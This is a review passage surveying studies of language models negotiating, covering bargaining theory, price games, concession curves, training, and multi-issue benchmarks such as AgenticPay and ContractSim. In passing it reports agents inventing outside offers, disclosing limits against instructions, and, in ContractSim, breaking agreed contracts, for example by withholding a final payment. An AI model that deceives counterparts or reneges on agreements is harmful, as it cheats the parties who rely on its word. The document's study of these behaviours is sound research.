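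A buyer who values the object highly is tempted to understate that value, and a seller who values it little is tempted to overstate theirs. The procedure therefore has to leave each of them enough profit to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A procedure that produced a sale whenever the buyer valued the object more than the seller did would have to leave the parties a combined expected profit of 1/3, but the sales would create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the other 1/6.

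The theorem also covers free-form haggling. For any equilibrium of any game, a mediator could ask both parties for their true values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither would have a reason to lie to the mediator, so bluffing can't achieve anything that honest reports can't. The proof requires every value in the two ranges to be possible. For example, if the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile sale.

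Myerson and Satterthwaite illustrate the loss with a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had analysed. The buyer and seller simultaneously write down a price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. With values spread evenly between $0 and $100, in equilibrium the seller asks for two thirds of his value plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of hers plus $8.33.

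A seller who values the object at $40 asks for $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33. They do not trade, although any price between $40 and $60 would have left both better off. In general, the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Yet Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game would realise more of the gains from trade on average.

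On the 0-to-1 scale, the expected gains in this game are 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%. Only 56% of worthwhile sales go through, a lower share because the sales that fail are the ones with the least to gain. Even the best possible bargaining can therefore produce a modest agreement rate, and a very high rate may mean that one side is conceding too easily.

### An early comparison with the theory

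In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra play buyer and seller. Each was given only its own limit, which was the buyer's value or the seller's cost. The researchers tried ten limits for each side, from $1,000 to $1,900, and ran ten conversations for every combination. The copies agreed in 91.8% of the conversations where the buyer's value was above the seller's cost, and in about 5% of those where it was below. They realised 92.7% of the possible gains from trade, and their prices differed from the midpoint between the two limits by an average of 8.7% of the surplus.

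Deng and colleagues contrast this with a ceiling of about 74% from later theoretical work, while warning that the settings are not directly comparable. The contrast is weaker than it looks because Chatterjee and Samuelson's traders reach 84%, so 74% can't be the ceiling for every distribution of values. Rational traders also lose sales because they hold out for better terms. In one of the printed dialogues, a buyer with a limit of $1,100 agreed to pay exactly $1,100. A buyer willing to pay its full limit loses few deals but may gain nothing from those it makes. In another dialogue with the same limits, the seller turned down $1,050 for an item that cost it $1,000 and asked for $1,200, and the buyer left.

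The researchers then told each copy both limits, as in Rubinstein's game, and inferred a discount factor from the prices. When they described the agents as busy and keen to close quickly, the seller, which always moved first, took about 78% of the surplus. Rubinstein's formula gives that split if both sides have a discount factor of 0.28. When they described the agents as patient, the seller took about 63%, which implies a factor of 0.59. When the agents were impatient and only the buyer knew both limits, the seller had no advantage.

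These factors summarize how much the first mover gained, and they change in the direction that theory predicts. They don't measure how much the model discounted later deals, since the agents lost nothing by taking another round.

### When delay has a price

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, set a numerical cost of delay and told both agents what it was. A manufacturer makes goods for $30 each and negotiates with a retailer that sells them for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two must agree on a quantity, which determines the total profit, and a total payment, which divides it, so the task involves slightly more than bargaining over a price.

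Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party plays its best strategy given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs sensibly as offers arrive. The table covers the main experiment (2,160 of their 9,840 negotiations), where each model played against a copy of itself. Both profit columns are percentages of the largest possible joint profit.

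| | Agreement | Rounds | Joint profit, ignoring delay | Joint profit, after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The flagship models found better contracts than the baseline models but took longer, and discounting erased their advantage. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max averaged 3.75 rounds, so its share of the possible profit fell from 98.7% before discounting to 50.8% after. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, averaged 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%.

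Part of the delay came from sellers' opening offers. In the equilibrium, a seller that moves first makes an offer that a high-demand retailer will accept and a low-demand one will refuse, so the seller learns from the response which kind it is facing. The models instead proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly the midpoint between the two levels of demand.

The drop from 95.4% to 66.2% depends heavily on the discount factors, which were 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 per round. At 0.4, a deal in the third round is worth 16% of the same deal in the first. A real exchange of messages between two models takes seconds, and few companies lose even 10% of a contract's value in that time. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test. The drop still shows that the models responded too weakly to a penalty for delay that their prompts spelled out. They settled faster when the retailer was very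 impatient, in 2.63 rounds compared with 3.39 when both sides were patient, but the benchmark was 1.25 in both cases.

The models also adjusted the profit split too little for differences in patience. With a discount factor of 0.4 for the retailer and 0.9 for the manufacturer, the benchmark gives the retailer about 13% of the profit, but the models gave it 40.2%. With the factors reversed, the retailer's benchmark share is about 91%, but the models gave it 70.9%. This looks like the human reluctance to accept lopsided splits, though a model that couldn't work out the equilibrium might also end up closer to an even split.

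The conditions Liang and Xu varied, together with the tier of the model, explain only about 15% of the variation in the retailer's share. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation. Much of the unexplained variation may come from differences between individual models. Playing against itself, GPT-5.2 gave the retailer 37.9% of the profit on average, while Qwen3-Max gave it 91.4%.

### Opening high and conceding

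Researchers studying how a price moves during a conversation first have to know which prices are offers. A seller who writes that similar bikes go for $300 may be asking for $300 or only describing the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore distinguished binding offers from talk. Their agents had separate commands for proposing a price, accepting or rejecting one, sending a message, and leaving. Only the first two could create a deal, so a program could score each negotiation without interpreting the messages.

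Every negotiation began with the seller's listing price and lasted at most ten rounds. Each of the five models played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Bergemann and colleagues scored whether a model respected its own limit, what share of the surplus it took, and how often it closed a deal when a good one existed. The table reports the share multiplied by the deal rate.

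| Model | Share as buyer, agreed deals | Share as buyer, all games | Share as seller, agreed deals | Share as seller, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles and had the highest deal rates, at 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its minimum price on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of the remaining distance to its minimum each round. With a minimum of $100, its first price would be $304 and its second about $192, close to the other sellers' opening prices.

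Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which a seller charges each buyer the most that buyer will pay. o3 started high and lowered its price in steps, so it could stop as soon as a buyer accepted. It took 88.4% of the surplus when bargaining with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% with a copy of itself.

A model can also get a large share without an extreme opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at about twice its minimum, like the rest, but still took a 72.6% share as a seller because it conceded more slowly than any other seller. Its slow concessions also led to the lowest deal rate among the sellers, 91.7%. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the opening price because it compares five models that differ in many ways. The prompts also advised every agent to open aggressively and make progressively smaller concessions, so the results partly reflect how well each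 model followed that advice.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, gave up 67% of the remaining distance to its limit each round, more than any other buyer, but still had the lowest deal rate, 86.4%, as well as the smallest share. Its share rose from 17% to 30% on expensive items, probably because the wider gap between the two limits left more room for mistakes. o3's share as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50% at every price level.

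### The shape of a concession

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tried to describe the whole path of a negotiator's offers with a curve. They used a house sale from an earlier experiment with people. The asking price was $240,000, the seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each played 100 games against themselves. The researchers then fitted this curve to each side's offers:

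offer at turn x = d + b·tanh(ax − c)

The tanh function traces an S shape between −1 and 1, so it can represent a negotiator who holds firm, gives way quickly and then holds firm again. The centre of the curve is d, and b is half the total distance that the offers move. The speed of the change depends on a, and its timing on c. From these, Shah and colleagues calculated a Concession-Rigidity Index for a negotiation of T turns:

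CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a|·T)

The offers change fastest over a stretch of length 1.32 / |a|. Over six turns, a negotiator with a = 1 makes most of its concession in a short burst and scores 0.78, while one with a = 0.3 spreads its concession out and scores 0.27. People scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer.

GPT-4.1-mini's typical buyer anchored at $225,000 and bought the house for $225,000, so it conceded almost nothing. This contradicts Shah and colleagues' suggestion that the model was too compliant. A buyer whose offers stay flat scores close to zero on the index because it makes no burst of concessions, but a buyer that concedes steadily scores about the same. The negotiations also lasted only five or six turns on average, which is very little data for fitting a curve with four parameters.

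People settled at a median price of $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the seller nothing. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $228,500 and o4-mini at $226,300. The results hardly changed when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language did not explain the prices.

Shah and colleagues attribute the low prices to buyers that anchored rigidly at the bottom of the range. A simpler explanation for that opening is that the prompts they print give the buyer a target price of $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum, so the buyer could open there without inferring that minimum. The larger failure was that several models playing the seller disclosed their minimum early, against their instructions.

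In a further test, the researchers changed the parties' bargaining power by describing their circumstances differently, but kept their limits the same. A strong seller had plenty of interest in the house and no need to hurry, while a weak one had to sell in a recession. When the prompts also described the house and the neighbourhood, o4-mini settled at a median of $226,300 with a strong seller and $235,000 with a weak one, although the strong seller should get the higher price. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios.

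Some agents also invented outside offers. By the study's count, o4-mini did so 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5%, and people 3%. A language model labeled the invented offers, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that the models were more dishonest. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better. They tested only four small models from one company, which can't support that conclusion, and o3's lead in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament counts against it.

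### Accepting a losing deal

Accepting a price beyond one's own limit is a clear mistake, so price games are useful for catching such errors. The errors have different causes. Deng and colleagues found that in early versions of their prompt, Gemini treated its minimum price as a target and settled for a little less. Repeating that the limit was absolute removed most of these cases. In the few that remained, the model reasoned that the price was close enough. In Bergemann and colleagues' games, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum under pressure from o3, a much stronger bargainer.

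Arithmetic seems to have been the main problem in Liang and Xu's experiment. Baseline models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagship models. In 109 of the 138 losing contracts, the retailer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The retailer has to average over uncertain demand to work out its expected revenue, while the manufacturer only has to multiply the quantity by $30.

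Nearly all the losing contracts involved the two models that don't reason at length before answering. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 36.2% and Qwen2.5-14B's was 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model that does reason. The two non-reasoning models were also among the oldest, so the experiment can't show that reasoning made the difference. A company using such a model could catch the error, whatever its cause, with a program that checks the profit before every acceptance.

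### Training a model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues also used their game to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on the model's share of the surplus and on whether it used the commands correctly and bargained consistently.

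Imitation made the models tougher bargainers. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B model's share of the surplus rose from 22.4% to 40.8% as a buyer and from 32.5% to 60.6% as a seller. But the 14B model became so selective as a seller that its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The 14B seller reached a deal in 99.0% of negotiations but took only 40.2% of the surplus, almost the same as before any training.

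Bergemann and colleagues attribute the losing deals to the reward. Its surplus part was zero for walking away or for a deal at a loss, and positive for any profitable deal. The models therefore had an incentive to close deals but no specific incentive to avoid losing ones. Against o3-mini, an opponent not used in training, the 8B seller initially accepted a deal in 4.0% of the games where no good one existed. That rate fell to 0.25% after imitation and rose to 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

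This explanation works well for the 14B seller. Before training, the seller earned 38% of the surplus over all the games where a deal was worthwhile. After imitation, it can have earned at most about 34%, because it missed half of its deals, so closing more of them was an improvement. The explanation works less well for the 8B buyer. Imitation raised both its share and its deal rate, and its average over all games went from 12% to 28%. After reinforcement learning, its share of agreed deals was 20.4%, so its average over all games was at most that. The reward should have favoured the tougher buyer that reinforcement learning started with, which suggests that something in the training process also went wrong.

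Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, got better results from reinforcement learning. They trained four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model as sellers in a game with seven to ten issues, some of which were distributive terms such as price, while others allowed trades. A seller scored from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, or −0.3 if it reached no agreement. After training, each seller played 1,152 negotiations against two buyers it had not trained against, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

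| Size of model | Before training | Gain at the standard learning rate | Score at triple the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion parameters | 0.422 | 0.001 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.023 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.063 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.078 | 0.623 |

At the standard learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step, the smallest model seemed unable to learn, but it improved when the researchers tripled the rate. After training, the 12-billion-parameter model scored well above Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) in the seller's role, though it had only matched them before. The researchers trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones, so the steady rise with size may not be due to size alone.

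The models' starting points may explain why these sellers became tougher while Bergemann and colleagues' models became softer. The three larger Gemma models already closed at least 99.7% of their deals, so they could improve their reward only by getting better terms. After imitation, Qwen3-14B was failing to close half of its deals as a seller, so the easiest way to earn more was to agree more often.

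Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate. It gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and nothing measurable against Claude Sonnet 5. It had trained against two other GPT models, so it had probably learned what works on that family. It also began more than half of its messages with "I appreciate".

### What the price leaves out

A price game measures how well a model claims value, but the result depends on both players. When a model plays both roles against itself, its average share is 50% by definition, however well it bargains. When it plays a different model, a larger share may reflect its own skill or a weaker opponent.

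The game also requires little understanding of the other side. A negotiator needs to estimate at most one number, the counterpart's limit. Zhang and colleagues' fixed concession rule closed almost every possible deal without interpreting any language. A model that does not identify its counterpart's priorities may therefore do well on price but miss every trade in a game with several issues.

When an agent looks for a trade involving terms other than price, a price game may not count it in the score, as with the free delivery in CraigslistBargain. In Bergemann and colleagues' game, the command for making an offer includes a space for side offers, and the prompts encourage agents to explore bonuses and bundles, but the payoff depends only on the price.

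Tabacof and Joglekar's game shows how much this can matter, because they could split each seller's gain by type of issue. For the two larger models, 75% to 81% of the gain came from the distributive terms. At the standard learning rate, the buyer's loss was about 90% of the seller's gain, and joint value barely changed. At three times that rate, the buyer's loss was only about half of the seller's gain, so the sellers had also created some value. In a price game, both results would have looked like better selling.

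A similar gap appears in Liang and Xu's contracts, which add only one issue, quantity, to the payment. Of the joint profit that the models failed to capture, measured before discounting, 63% was lost in deals that were profitable for both sides but set the wrong quantity. If the two sides had negotiated only the payment, all of those deals would have counted as fully efficient.

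## Integrative tasks: creating joint value across several issues

Two parties negotiating over several issues can quickly reach a deal that benefits both, yet still miss much of the available value. Davidson and colleagues studied this in early chat models. They used a single story, in which two models advise a landlord and a prospective tenant, and systematically varied the payoff tables.

### The rental game

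The rent runs from $500 to $1,500 in steps of $100. Each step up gives the landlord a point and takes one from the tenant. The right to sublet is also distributive, since the landlord wants to allow no days a year and the tenant wants ten. The length of the lease is a compatible issue, because both parties get 0 points for six months and 10 for three years. The researchers could make the game distributive, compatible, integrative or a mixture by including one or two issues and weighting them the same or differently for the two parties. If the parties leave any issue unsettled, both score zero.

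In each turn, the model writes a private note of up to 64 words, followed by an acceptable outcome for each issue, and then a public message of up to 64 words. The counterpart sees only the message. The talks last at most ten rounds. A program counts an agreement when both sides' notes list the same outcomes.

The notes also allow two checks on consistency, which Davidson and colleagues call faithfulness. A model is internally faithful if it never offers terms worse for itself than those its own note lists as acceptable. To measure external faithfulness, the researchers have the model write down, before it makes an offer, what it thinks the counterpart would accept. If it then offers more than that, it gives value away by its own estimate. GPT-4 scored 0.91 on the internal measure and 0.92 on the external one, where 1 is perfect. Google's chat-bison scored 0.79 and 0.61. Neither measure tests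 whether the model's beliefs about its counterpart are correct.

The table shows self-play results for two of the games. Payoffs run from 0 to 1 and cover only the games that ended in agreement.

| Model | Compatible issue: agreed | Payoff | Two distributive issues, different weights: agreed | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.99 | 5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.78 | 35% | 0.55 |
| Claude 2 | 75% | 0.61 | 68% | 0.53 |
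| chat-bison | 46% | 0.92 | 19% | 0.52 |
| Command | 60% | 0.78 | 35% | 0.56 |
| Command-light | 35% | 0.82 | 30% | 0.45 |

The compatible game should be easy, since the length of the lease is the only issue and both sides want the longest one. Claude 2 reached agreement more often than any other model but averaged 0.61, which is about what both sides get from a two-year lease when both want three years. GPT-4 nearly always found the best outcome when it reached agreement, but it failed to agree in 42% of games.

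In the integrative game, a pair that splits both issues down the middle gets 0.5 each, whatever the weights. The best possible average depends on how far the weights differ. If each party's weights add up to 1, the joint payoff is highest when each issue goes entirely to the party that values it more:

best average payoff = ½ × the sum, over all issues, of the larger of the two weights

This is 0.5 when the parties' weights are identical, so there is nothing to gain by trading, and 1 when their weights are completely opposed. If one party weights the issues 3 to 1 and the other 1 to 3, like issues P and Q in the worked example, it is 0.75. Five of the six models scored between 0.52 and 0.56, so they barely improved on splitting everything in half, and Command-light did worse than that. GPT-4's 0.52 probably comes from a single deal, because it averaged just over 15 runs per game and reached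 agreement in 5% of them.

These models therefore had trouble agreeing at all, partly for reasons that had little to do with bargaining. GPT-4 would get close to a deal and then keep making small moves towards the midpoint, such as from $925 to $942, as if the talks had no end. Showing it the round number raised its agreement rate by almost 50%, and the results above include that change. Meta's LLaMA 2 models couldn't keep to their roles and didn't qualify for the main experiment.

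Most models reached agreement more often when playing against other models than against themselves. Across all games, chat-bison's agreement rate rose from 19% in self-play to 43% in cross-play, and GPT-4's from 28% to 42%, while Claude 2's fell from 61% to 50%. In two-issue games with room for joint gains, GPT-4 had the highest average payoff when it reached agreement (0.62), followed by GPT-3.5 (0.61). Across all those games, including those without agreement, GPT-3.5 had a higher average payoff than GPT-4 (0.26 to 0.21) because it agreed more often.

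*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) suggests that GPT-4 wrote better than it bargained. Five experts rated possible replies in human negotiations on a scale of 1 to 5. In dialogues from *Deal or No Deal?*, GPT-4's replies were about as coherent as the human ones (4.47 compared with 4.50) but less strategic (4.04 compared with 4.39). The gap in strategy was smaller, and not statistically significant, in the campsite dialogues. GPT-4 also averaged only 65% on questions about finished negotiations, such as how many points a deal was worth, and it is hard to improve a deal without being able to score it reliably.

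### Price and terms in AgenticPay

By 2026, models could usually finish a negotiation. AgenticPay, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests the terms they agree to. It has 160 tasks, five for each combination of four kinds of business and eight market structures. The products come from real listings and include Amazon goods, New York taxi trips, restaurant menus and Airbnb flats. The agents see pictures of them and negotiate the price and other terms, such as the delivery time and return policy for a purchase or the length of a lease.

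Each side has hidden weights that put a dollar value on every term:

- buyer's payoff = buyer's top price − price + value of the terms to the buyer
- seller's payoff = price − seller's minimum + value of the terms to the seller

A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller without changing their joint surplus, which is the sum of their payoffs, so only the other terms can increase that surplus. Suppose an extra month on a lease costs the tenant $20 in lost flexibility and is worth $50 to the landlord. Adding the month creates $30 of joint surplus. If the tenant also gets $35 off the total rent, each side is $15 better off.

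Anyone who can see both sets of weights can easily find the best contract. They set each term with a numerical range, such as the length of a lease, at whichever end gives the higher combined value. For a term with a list of options, they choose the option with the highest combined value. The parties can then use the price to divide the gains as they like. Dividing the gains is easier here than in the worked example, where A could compensate B for a concession on one issue only by giving way on another.

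The agents have 20 rounds to reach a deal. In each round, an agent privately writes a model of its partner and then sends a message containing a complete contract. The deal closes when both sides propose the same contract, and it is valid if neither side ends up below its walk-away value. The table's surplus column counts failed negotiations and invalid deals as zero. The last two columns give GlobalScore, the benchmark's composite score out of 100.

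| Model | Ran out of time | Average rounds | Joint surplus captured, all tasks | Score, two parties | Score, markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 5.7 | 54% | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 4.5 | 41% | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 6.6 | 43% | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 3.2 | 35% | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 3.2 | 29% | 31.5 | 20.0 |

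Few negotiations ran out of time, and most ended with more than 13 rounds to spare. But the models' contracts captured on average only 57% (InternVL3-38B) to 67% (Gemini) of the available joint surplus. The models may have missed an even larger share of the value they could have gained by trading across issues. For example, a buyer might be willing to pay $60 more than the seller's minimum, and the right terms could add another $40. A pair that gets the $60 but only $5 of the $40 has captured 65% of the surplus but missed most of the gains from trading across issues.

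The low timeout rates also make the weaker models look more dependable than they were. InternVL3-38B captured 57% of the surplus in its agreed contracts but 29% over all tasks, so roughly half of its negotiations seem to have ended without a valid deal, although only 8.2% ran out of time. The gap was smaller for Gemini, which captured 67% in agreed contracts and 54% over all tasks.

Liu and colleagues also counted the deals that were both efficient and fairly split. A deal qualified if it lay within 0.05 of the frontier and the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.20. This fairness test is lenient, since a contract that captures the whole surplus can pass with a split of 72 to 28. Even so, at most 8.9% of any model's agreements qualified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of all its agreements were also fair. For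 GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%. An agent with one client may have good reason to want a lopsided deal, so the stronger criticism is that nearly four in five of Claude's agreements weren't close to efficient.

The prompts may be partly at fault. The template for the partner model requires an estimate of the counterpart's price limit, a guess at its tactics and a plan, but not a guess at which of the other terms the counterpart cares about. The prompts also describe each side's weights as private, which may discourage the agents from exchanging the information they need to trade.

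### From two parties to a market

The average GlobalScore falls from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 when there are several buyers or sellers. The two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B, lose 7.7 and 11.5 points, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lose less than 2.

Market scores depend on whom an agent chooses to negotiate with as well as how well it bargains, so this fall isn't purely a decline in bargaining. The benchmark measures every deal against the largest surplus that any buyer and seller could have produced together. If the best-matched pair could create $100 and the pair that actually negotiates can create at most $80, a perfect contract with an equal split scores about 71 out of 100.

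Liu and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold from Qwen3-VL-32B to see what each contributed.

| Version | Score, two parties | Score, markets |
|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| Without product images | 25.8 | 19.6 |
| Without the partner model | 27.4 | 17.5 |

Removing the images lowered the score more with two parties, while removing the partner model lowered it more in markets. The researchers conclude that tracking counterparts matters most when there are several of them. The drops look real, but they differ between the two settings by only about 2 points, and this model's overall score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across runs. A more elaborate scaffold, which simulated the counterpart's replies to several candidate messages, raised the score from 24.5 to 25.9 on a subset of 32 tasks, a gain small enough to be chance.

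### Does the scoring produce the result?

The low GlobalScores are partly an artefact of the formula and its chosen weights. Two parties that capture 67% of the surplus and split it evenly in the first round score about 56, because the formula multiplies their shares. Gemini's overall score of 42.3 therefore doesn't mean that it captured 42% of the value.

The unclaimed surplus doesn't depend on that formula because it is calculated by adding the two payoffs and dividing by the maximum, with no bonus for agreement or equality. Liu and colleagues also report the Nash product and the payoff of the worse-off party, and every model is far from the maximum on both. Gemini scores highest, with a Nash product of 0.075 out of 0.25 and a worse-off party's payoff of 0.148 out of 0.5.

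The researchers also rescored the finished contracts with different weights on the non-price terms. The Nash product rose for all five models when those terms counted for half as much, and fell for all five when they counted for one and a half times as much. The changes were small (Gemini's product rose to 0.079 and fell to 0.066), but their direction is what would be expected if the models handled price better than the other terms. However, the agents had negotiated under the original weights, so rescoring can't show how they would have behaved under the new ones.

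Chance doesn't explain the result either. Over three runs of the whole benchmark, the standard deviation of each model's score was between 0.9 and 2.0 points. On the smaller subset, Gemini's score stayed between 41.9 and 42.6 across different settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is.

Even with these checks, the 67% figure is hard to interpret because the benchmark has no human or random baseline. But it does show that better contracts were available in most of the negotiations.

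### From agreement to a good agreement

A high agreement rate does not by itself show skill. Even if neither party would accept a deal worse than walking away, an agreement shows only that the deal meets that minimum for both, and it could still be a poor one.

The last step fails because, in a game with several issues, a deal can easily be better than no deal without being efficient. The worked example has 1,331 possible deals, and 848 of them leave both A and B at or above their walk-away values. Only 17 of those 848 are on the Pareto frontier. Two agents that stopped at the first mutually acceptable deal would agree every time but almost never reach an efficient deal. In a price game, by contrast, stopping there would cost one of the parties money without reducing the total.

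In *Mind or Message?*, 160 pairs of agents agreed 96.2% of the time, in about six turns, but only 0.7% of their deals were on the Pareto frontier, where neither agent can gain without the other losing. In the transcripts, the agents exchange package offers and make concessions, so a reader without the payoff tables would probably think they were negotiating well.

The middle step can also fail. InternVL3-38B's results suggest that a model may often accept deals it should refuse. A program that checks for losses would catch this more reliably than a count of agreements.

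The agreement rate also stops distinguishing between models when nearly all of their negotiations end in a deal. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has 18 models run an online shop for a simulated year, which includes bargaining with suppliers over price. Of 12,060 completed sessions with honest suppliers, 73 ended without a deal. The models still differed in the share of the bargaining range they kept, from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7. Accepting the supplier's first quote would have scored 0.50.

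A model can have a very high agreement rate because it accepts poor offers. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train small models to represent a person's interests. In one task, the model arranges a meeting for someone with private preferences about the time. Before training, it often accepted the counterpart's proposed slot without comparing it with the alternatives. After training, the share of meetings successfully scheduled fell to 74%, but the share of outcomes with the highest possible value to its client rose from 16% to 38%, and the share worth nothing fell from 63% to 35%. In a job negotiation, the trained models secured the worker's preferred workplace in 68% to 72% of agreements, up from 39%.

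Models don't always waste value when they agree. In Liang and Xu's negotiations over quantity and payment, the models captured 95.4% of the possible profit before discounting. The prompts gave both sides the payoff formulas, so the retailer, which knew the demand, could work out the most profitable quantity without learning anything about the manufacturer's priorities. AgenticPay's agents first had to discover what the other side wanted. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, including the number of terms, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from hidden preferences.

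### Newer models and longer contracts

Parties to a real contract have to work out what each clause is worth without a table of values. Agents must do the same in ContractSim, a test that Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. In its main setting, a customer and a caterer negotiate several weeks of deliveries in ordinary prose. Ingredient prices can change, food can spoil and deliveries to the caterer can go missing, and only the caterer knows how likely these events are.

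Once the two sides agree on a contract, a language model translates it into formal obligations. A program then calculates each side's expected payoff if each acted in its own best interest while keeping to the contract. These expected payoffs serve as a payoff table, and the program can also search for contracts that would have been better for both sides.

Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in every pairing, in six environments with different amounts of uncertainty. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When nothing could go wrong, their contracts were fairly efficient, and some reached the Pareto frontier. These results are much better than those of the older models in AgenticPay, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

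The contracts were much worse when uncertainty was high. In each of the four easier environments, all nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two most unpredictable environments, only three pairings did so in one and seven in the other. Across all six environments, 15.1% of the agreed contracts left at least one party worse off than having no deal. Models in both roles also passed over good offers and later accepted worse ones.

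Parties have reasons to withhold private information, but they can do so and still reach better deals than the models did. Sajja and colleagues showed this with a simple program that doesn't share its private information. It starts with an ambitious target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and responds to each offer with a random variation that meets its current target. The program reached mutually beneficial contracts even under high uncertainty, and its advantage over the models grew as conditions became less predictable. The comparison somewhat favors the program, since the researchers ran it with many different minimum targets and plotted its best results, while they averaged three contracts for each pair of models.

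The models made little use of the flexibility of prose contracts. A contract could have let the caterer make up a shortfall the following week, or replace a missing dish with another of equal value. Such clauses make the best available contracts more valuable when supplies are unreliable, but the models seldom added them unless the prompt suggested it. When it did, the added clauses hardly improved the caterer's chance of fulfilling the contract. Suggesting such clauses was apparently not enough to get the models to write ones that addressed the actual risk.

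ContractSim also tests whether models keep their agreements, which a payoff table assumes both sides will do. The researchers gave the models ready-made contracts to carry out with a program that complied as long as the model did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42% of games as the supplier. The prompts had told the models only to maximise their own payoff. When the researchers forbade breaches or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, and the models earned less.

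## Knowing a counterpart's preferences and using them

A negotiator has to complete four steps to gain from a trade across issues. In the worked example, suppose A and B have provisionally agreed on the midpoint for P and Q and on 10 for C, which gives them 60 points each.

1. Infer the counterpart's priorities. A has to learn from the conversation that B cares mainly about Q.
2. Find a trade. A has to work out that giving up Q in return for P would leave both sides better off.
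3. Propose it. A offers to set Q at 0 if B will set P at 10.
4. Obtain something in return. A has to hold on to Q until B agrees to give up P.

If A skips the last step and concedes Q, A drops to 50 points while B rises to 90. Joint value still increases from 120 to 140, and the deal is on the Pareto frontier, so researchers who measure only efficiency will miss this mistake. They also need to check which side gained.

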